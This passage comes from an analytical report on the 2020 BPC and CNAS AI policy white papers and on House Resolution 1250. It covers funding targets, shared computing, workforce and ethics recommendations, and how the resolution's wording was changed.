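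The last recommendation is to reform the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, which funds federal job training and a network of more than 2,500 job centres. Funding for the federal workforce system had fallen by over 40% since 2001, and some blamed the cuts for its poor results. But BPC reported broad agreement among state boards, academics and think tanks that the programmes had failed to match training to the job market. BPC wanted to merge overlapping programmes, add apprenticeships and last-mile training, and have job-centre counsellors advise workers on their learning accounts.

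BPC expected Congress to renew the act soon, but its authorisation ran out in 2020 and Congress kept the programmes going through annual spending bills. The House passed a bipartisan rewrite in April 2024, but congressional leaders dropped it from a spending deal that December.

The remaining workforce recommendations are mostly about schools and colleges. Congressional committees would study how to update education for AI (Recommendation 13). Students could move course credits between colleges more easily and build up short credentials towards a degree (Recommendations 14 to 16). A federal programme would train teachers and send more of them to disadvantaged districts (Recommendation 17). The government would also study hiring based on skills (Recommendation 20).

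### The $25 billion target

The research paper contains two spending targets. The Bipartisan Policy Center and CNAS asked the government to immediately double AI research funding outside defence, from nearly $1 billion to $2 billion a year. NSCAI had already proposed this, and the White House planned to reach the same figure by 2022, according to VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding*. They also called for $25 billion a year by fiscal year 2025 for all federal AI research, including defence.

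The larger figure came from CNAS's 2019 report. CNAS started from about $4 billion of unclassified defence research on AI in fiscal year 2020, added the nearly $1 billion requested for other agencies, and proposed multiplying the sum by five, to about $25 billion. It argued that this was affordable because $25 billion was less than 19% of the president's request for all unclassified research that year. That implies a total request of at least $132 billion, of which the existing $5 billion for AI was just under 4%.

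The research paper repeats the 19% figure but also says that other fields should not lose money. If AI research gained $20 billion and nothing else changed, the total would rise to about $152 billion and AI's share would be about 16%. The same recommendation also calls for a much larger increase, raising all federal research spending from about 0.7% to 1.2% of GDP. In an economy of roughly $21 trillion, that is more than an extra $100 billion a year.

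Neither CNAS nor BPC calculated what $25 billion would buy. CNAS compared it with the Manhattan Project, which cost $23 billion in 2018 dollars over five years, and with the Apollo programme. These comparisons show that the country could afford the sum, but not that AI research needed it. A White House advisory council proposed a smaller amount, $10 billion by 2030. In CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020), Lynne Parker, the administration's deputy chief technology officer, said that the right number was more than $2 billion but that $200 billion, which some had suggested, might be an overreach. She said the government first needed to know what it was already spending, which it had worked out for civilian agencies only a few months earlier.

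Tim Hwang, an AI researcher at CSET, similarly complained to National Journal in July 2020 that much of the policy discussion was about throwing more money at AI, when the country needed to decide what specifically it wanted to advance. He was talking about bills then in Congress, two weeks before the research paper came out, but his criticism also applies to the $25 billion target. Ritchie Frierson (2024), in *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority*, likewise warned that focusing on government spending totals can mislead.

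BPC and CNAS partly answered Hwang's question by giving priority to risky basic research that companies have little reason to fund. They named some candidates, including new kinds of chips and AI methods that need less data. CNAS had also wanted the money to rise in phases, so that agencies could plan and measure results. But the paper does not divide the $25 billion among these priorities, and Congress could have spent all of it without resolving the question.

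The paper also does not identify who would pay. At the launch, Schmidt wanted research funding doubled within five years in a way that "doesn't take from everyone else". Hurd suggested using savings from more efficient government purchasing, but those savings are uncertain and would reach researchers only if Congress chose to spend them on research. In an email quoted by Edwards (2020), in *Report Calls for Significant Increase in Federal AI Research Spending to $25B*, Hurd acknowledged that the funding is also politically difficult because research may take years to show results, while many other priorities compete for the money. Kelly told Axios that the pandemic had also made legislation harder.

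Federal spending on AI research passed the smaller target but almost certainly fell short of the larger one, $25 billion. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts spending outside defence at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. To reach $25 billion, defence would have had to spend $21.7 billion, more than five times its 2020 figure. The totals also depend on what counts as AI. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, includes machine learning but reports research on robots under a separate heading.

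In its 2021 final report, NSCAI set funding targets for 2025 of $16 billion outside defence and $8 billion within it, which together come close to the BPC and CNAS figure. It wanted civilian funding to reach $32 billion in 2026. SCSP (2024), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, complained that spending was far below that level.

American companies kept their lead in AI anyway. They invested about $109 billion in 2024, almost twelve times as much as Chinese firms, according to CNAS's *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025). This counts against the idea that the country needed $25 billion of public money by 2025 to stay ahead. But CSIS argues that companies mostly fund late-stage work and build on publicly funded research from decades earlier. If so, the harm from missing the target may not appear for years.

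### Computing, data and standards

BPC and CNAS were more specific about what researchers lacked. Machine learning increasingly depended on computing power and large datasets that universities could not afford. In March 2020 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and the leaders of 22 universities asked for a task force to plan a National Research Cloud. Recommendation 3 is for Congress to convene that task force, or a similar one, to set up a National Compute and Data Resource. Researchers would share computing power and data that the government owned or paid for, so that they could pursue good ideas without a company's budget.

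House members had introduced a bill to do this on 4 June 2020, two months before the research paper, according to AIP's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020). The bill proposed a task force of twelve to study whether the resource was feasible and how to run it, with four members each from government, universities and private organisations.

Congress included the task force in the defence authorisation act that became law in January 2021. Two years later the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, using computing time and services contributed by federal agencies and companies. In 2025 it sought an organisation to run a lasting version. This is one of the closest matches between a recommendation and a later result, but universities and legislators were already pursuing the idea when the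 paper supported it.

Four other recommendations would also spread access to computing and data:

- Congress would extend broadband in rural areas, where over 19 million people lacked fixed service (Recommendation 4).
- Universities would compete for grants to build clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that train most AI systems, which rural and underserved areas could use (Recommendation 5).
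- The Energy Department would open more time on its supercomputers to researchers (Recommendation 6).
- Data from federally funded research would become public where privacy allowed (Recommendation 7).

Recommendation 2 would fund new AI methods that need less data and computing. Parker had explained in January 2020 that a small child who has seen a few drawings of a fish can recognise a real one in an aquarium, while the AI systems of the time needed vast numbers of examples. She considered China's access to data to be America's greatest relative weakness, and said a breakthrough in methods that need less data could remove China's advantage almost overnight.

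OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, could learn a new task from a handful of examples, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. Later systems used even more data and computing power. Users gained some of the flexibility Parker described, but universities were even less able to afford to build a leading model, which made the shared computing resource more important.

The paper's proposal on standards also came from CNAS's 2019 report. Recommendation 14 is to create a White House subcommittee on AI standards and measurement, under an existing committee that coordinates AI work across agencies. The White House science office and NIST would lead it jointly. BPC and CNAS reasoned that officials could not regulate or fund AI sensibly without knowing how well it worked, and that researchers tend to improve whatever the field measures.

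BPC and CNAS warned that AI tests would need regular replacement and gave the example of GLUE, a set of language tests from New York University. AI systems soon reached its top scores, so researchers built a harder version called SuperGLUE. AI systems passed SuperGLUE's human baseline by January 2021, five months after the paper came out.

Recommendation 8 asks the congressional tax committees to hold hearings on incentives for private research. The options include faster write-offs for equipment, lower taxes on income from patents, and a "super-deduction", which lets a company deduct more than it spent. The tax code instead became less favorable to research in 2022, when a 2017 law began requiring companies to deduct domestic research costs over five years. A 2025 law let companies deduct them at once again.

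Recommendations 9 to 11, on allied research and military cooperation, also appear in the national security paper. The other two aim to bring technical experts into government. Recommendation 12 would make it easier to borrow staff from universities and states and to move them between agencies. Recommendation 13 would expand programmes such as the U.S. Digital Service, which placed technologists in federal agencies, and a Pentagon hiring scheme for cyber staff that had halved recruitment times.

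In January 2025 President Trump renamed the Digital Service the U.S. DOGE Service and gave it a new role in his efficiency drive. His allies still worry about the shortage of expertise. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted AI's rising demand for energy years in advance, but that the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to do so.

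## The ethics paper and the House resolution

The fourth paper deals with the harm that AI can do to people through bias and the loss of privacy. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and Ethics* sets out five principles drawn from BPC's roundtables:

- The government should fund more research on bias, fairness and privacy in AI.
- It should encourage a more diverse AI workforce, partly to reduce unfair bias.
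- It should encourage voluntary standards that give developers shared terms and good practices for dealing with bias.
- Regulation should build on existing rules where possible and depend on how risky each use of AI is.
- Privacy needs its own legislation, which should take account of AI without treating the two subjects as one.

More specific recommendations follow from these. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, picked out three in *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020): that Congress pass a federal data privacy law, that it pay NIST to develop optional technical standards, and that the government publish benchmark datasets for some uses of AI. Developers can use such datasets to check whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another.

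### Existing law first

BPC's main example is a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients and suggest what resources each should get. If the hospital had spent less on one group because those patients had less access to care, a system trained on its records could treat low spending as a sign of low need and keep recommending less for that group.

Under BPC's principles, the hospital's duties under civil rights and medical law would apply first. The system would face stricter rules than one that schedules cleaning, because its mistakes could kill people. Voluntary standards would give the hospital and its supplier an agreed way to look for bias, and federal research would improve the methods for finding it. A privacy law would cover the patients' records.

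The principles do not settle every question BPC raised about the hospital. BPC also asked how far the system should favor saving lives over improving life for the terminally ill, and whether only humans should make final decisions about treatment. Existing law and technical standards are little help with the first question, which is a choice between values.

Hurd used a simpler example at the August launch to argue for existing law, saying that an algorithm, like a bank teller, cannot discriminate when issuing a home loan. He had learned this from working with Kelly, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's transcript. He thought the law applied whether the fault lay in the algorithm or in how someone used it, although developers could work to a different standard before releasing a product.

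This approach covers AI immediately, without Congress having to define it first. Reason Foundation's *Existing laws already fight AI housing discrimination* makes a similar argument about housing, where companies have used algorithms for decades under the same anti-discrimination laws. The idea also appeals to some Democrats who favor strict regulation. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "breaking the law with fancy new tools is still breaking the law", according to her office's transcript (2023).

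But an algorithm is harder to question than a teller. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and a machine-learning system may not produce reasons that anyone can understand. During the Biden administration, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that this duty applied however complex their algorithms were. The bureau has since rescinded that guidance, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2026). The duty remains in the statute, but lenders that use opaque systems have less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it.

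An executive order of April 2025 also directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it to. Much algorithmic bias is like this, because a system can pick up a pattern from its data that no one at the bank wanted or noticed.

Hurd knew that his approach depended on the regulators. He said at the launch that the federal housing department needed to understand AI well enough to recognise when someone was using it to discriminate, and that the congressional committees overseeing the department needed to understand it too. Training would help regulators who lack expertise, but it would not help if an administration chose not to enforce the rules.

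In testimony summarised by Rep. Sylvia Garcia's office, Nicol Turner Lee, who had moderated BPC's session on bias, proposed that Congress update the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. She said Congress should start by clarifying how these laws apply to digital discrimination, because most of them predate the internet.

### Voluntary or mandatory standards

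EPIC agreed with BPC that a privacy law was needed but disagreed about standards. It wanted a mandatory baseline for AI systems, although it did not argue for one in its notice on the ethics paper.

The best argument for a mandatory baseline is that the people at risk have no say in which standard a company follows. The companies that adopt voluntary standards are likely to be those that already worry about bias. Someone who applies to a less careful lender does not choose its software and may not know that it uses any. EPIC later advised NIST to prioritize protecting affected individuals and holding developers and users accountable, citing harms that were already occurring (EPIC, *AI and Human Rights*).

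The Bipartisan Policy Center's best argument is that nobody has agreed on what a mandatory standard should measure. In its comments to NIST, it noted that many measures of fairness are mutually exclusive. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay it. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would make no mistakes, but it would approve applicants from the first group twice as often.

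If the law required equal approval rates and the lender still made 90 loans, it would approve 45 people from each group. It would have to reject 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would default. Both rules are reasonable definitions of fairness, but this lender cannot follow both.

BPC also observed that the harm caused by an error depends on how AI is used. When AI reads a cancer scan, a false alarm leads to unnecessary procedures, while a missed tumour delays treatment. A rule that treated the two errors as equally serious would make little medical sense.

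These are good reasons not to write a single measure of fairness into law. They are less persuasive against mandatory standards in general, because Congress could require companies to test for bias and disclose the results without setting a pass mark.

BPC came close to this position on the government's own systems. The House Oversight Committee already used a scorecard to grade federal agencies' management of information technology, and BPC wanted Congress to use it to check that agencies applied NIST's framework. Hurd liked the idea too. In FedScoop's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020), he recalled that he had been suspicious of the scorecard at first but it "really did change behaviors".

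NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after BPC sent it three rounds of comments. The framework is voluntary. Organisations that follow it assign responsibility for AI risks, identify the risks in each use, measure them, and decide which to deal with first. BPC had asked for guidance on which measures of fairness suit which uses, but NIST largely left that choice to the organisations.

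The framework has since gained some legal weight. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, companies can defend themselves by showing that they substantially comply with it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. BPC, by contrast, had treated a diverse workforce as one of the main protections against bias.

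The privacy law that BPC and EPIC both wanted has made less progress. The leading bills of 2022 and 2024 never reached a floor vote, and Congress seems to have passed neither a comprehensive privacy law nor a general AI law by late 2026. States have passed their own AI laws. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, Congress rejected proposals to override all of these state laws, but the idea came back in the annual defence bill.

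### Why a resolution, and how the House adopted it

Hurd and Kelly wanted the House to endorse the four papers' main ideas before anyone tried to turn them into law. At the launch, Hurd attributed the choice of a resolution to "jurisdiction", a word he said he hated. An AI bill has to go through every committee that claims part of the subject, and the committees fight over it. A resolution could set a general direction, and later Congresses could write separate bills for individual recommendations. At another event in September 2020, he said that narrow bills would be easier to pass, FedScoop reported.

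Hurd and Kelly introduced H.Con.Res. 116 on 16 September 2020 as a concurrent resolution, which needs the agreement of both the House and the Senate but does not become law. According to ProPublica (2020), it had 14 cosponsors, eight Democrats and six Republicans. The resolution still faced the problem of jurisdiction, because the House referred it to six committees: Science, Education and Labor, Oversight, Foreign Affairs, Energy and Commerce, and Ways and Means.

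The concurrent resolution went no further. On 4 December, Hurd introduced a revised version, H.Res. 1250, as a simple resolution, which needs only the House's approval. He probably stopped seeking the Senate's approval because the session was almost over and he was about to retire. The eight cosponsors listed in LegiScan's *US HR1250* (2020) again came from both parties and included Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the Science Committee.

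On 8 December, Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to take the resolution away from the six committees and consider it at once. Nobody objected, and the House agreed to it without a debate or a recorded vote (Congressional Record, 2020). Unanimous consent shows that no member present cared enough to block the text, but it is weak evidence that many members supported or had read it.

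The press made the resolution sound more consequential than it was. In *Hurd and Kelly’s national AI strategy resolution passes House*, Nyczepir reported that the Senate had yet to take it up, but a simple House resolution never goes to the Senate.

### From 78 actions to 48

Nyczepir also reported that the resolution contained 78 actions, as did MeriTalk and, in September, FedScoop's *Hurd, Kelly make final push to create a national AI strategy*. The adopted text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1250* (2020), contains about 48 separate calls for action. A draft of the earlier version dated 3 September, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of Congress* (2020), has about 54.

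The figure 78 probably came from the white papers. The first three contain 25, 25 and 14 numbered recommendations, 64 in all, so the total would be 78 if the ethics paper had 14. Ripon Advance reported that Hurd, his colleagues and BPC had "identified 78 specific actions", which fits this explanation. But a week after introducing the resolution, Hurd spoke of "80-plus recommendations". Both totals include some proposals twice, because the security paper repeats one recommendation and shares three with the research paper.

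The adopted text covers most of the papers' subjects but leaves out much of what made the recommendations specific.

| Subject | White papers | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AI research funding | $25 billion a year by 2025 | "increase investments", with no figure |
| Chipmaking tools | Joint export controls with Japan and the Netherlands | Work with allies to prevent misuse of AI |
| Military machine learning | Avoid safety-critical uses until systems are more reliable, interpretable and secure | Put non-critical tasks first until systems meet standards of "reliability, interoperability, and security" |
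| China and Russia | Explore crisis communications | Establish crisis communications procedures |
| Shared computing for researchers | Convene a task force to set up a national resource | Congress "should consider establishing" a resource |
| Pell Grants for short job courses | Extend eligibility | Not mentioned |
| Lifelong Learning Accounts | Create accounts that employers help to fund | Not mentioned |
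| Privacy | Enact a federal law | "advance Federal privacy reforms" |

The only trace of the chip proposal in the resolution is in its findings, which give background and do not call for action. They describe export controls on chipmaking equipment as an important policy tool, but do not name the allies whose consent the policy needed or mention presumptive denial.

The sponsors seem to have removed the $25 billion and the Lifelong Learning Accounts before any committee received the resolution, since both were already missing from the draft of 3 September. That draft still included a pilot programme for Pell Grants and a call to "enact" privacy legislation. EPIC's *Reps. Hurd, Kelly Introduce Resolution to Guide U.S. AI Policy* (2020) quotes from the privacy wording, so it was still there when Hurd and Kelly introduced the resolution.

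The later changes probably helped satisfy the committees. Education and Labor was responsible for Pell Grants, and Energy and Commerce for much of privacy law. The section on national security hardly changed after September, and Armed Services was not among the six committees. Hurd had hoped a resolution would spare him a fight over jurisdiction, but he may have avoided one only by giving up wording that a committee might have objected to.

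The House also softened the ethics paper's central idea. The draft made existing regulation the starting point for federal oversight of AI. The House changed the starting point to a review of existing regulation, which leaves more room to conclude that it is inadequate. It also replaced "must" with "should" where the draft required regulators to consider the level of risk.

The House strengthened the September draft by adding a clause that calls on agencies to develop policies for identifying the data used to train the algorithms they rely on. Without this information, it is hard to investigate whether an agency's system learned its bias from its data.

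The change from "interpretable" to "interoperability" looks like a mistake. An interpretable system is one whose reasoning people can follow, while interoperable systems can work together. The national security paper called for both, but it argued for keeping machine learning out of safety-critical work partly on the grounds that experts could not explain its outputs. Two allied weapons could exchange data and still be impossible to understand. The apparent error was already in the September draft, and nobody corrected it in the three months before the House adopted the text.

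The resolution also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a product in a limited market under a regulator's supervision. A House bill, H.R. 4801, would create them for AI in finance and waive certain rules during the test. ACA International (2026), a trade association for debt collectors, traces the bill to the work of a later congressional task force, so it is unclear whether the 2020 resolution influenced it.

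### How much influence the papers had

In *BPC Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023), the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) claimed only that the papers "provided several recommendations that H.Res.1250 incorporated". The texts support this. The resolution even advises security agencies to compare countries by both their capabilities and their conditions, a distinction that comes from the national security paper. On the House floor, Kelly traced the resolution to the hearings she and Hurd had held in 2018 and to more than a year's work with BPC (*National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2020).

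The papers' influence on the law is harder to show. The main AI legislation of that Congress was the National AI Initiative Act, which began as a separate House bill in March 2020, four months before the first paper came out. Congress included it in the annual defence authorisation act. The House approved the final version on 8 December, the same day it adopted Hurd and Kelly's resolution, and the act became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto.

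The Initiative Act did several things that the resolution could only recommend. It created a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI, authorised money for research institutes, and set up the task force on shared computing. It instructed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also established an advisory committee, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2023) later urged to press for rules on federal agencies' use of AI.

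H.Res. 1250 cannot have shaped the act, because negotiators had finished the text the day before Hurd introduced the resolution. All four white papers were available during the House and Senate negotiations and could have shaped it, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Congress was also moving separately towards a larger role for NIST. In a report on the 2021 appropriations, a House committee encouraged the agency to carry out its own earlier plan for AI standards, according to NIST's *A Report to Congress*. BPC's call to fund NIST's work on voluntary standards therefore already had support in Congress, and NIST would probably have written its framework without the ethics paper.
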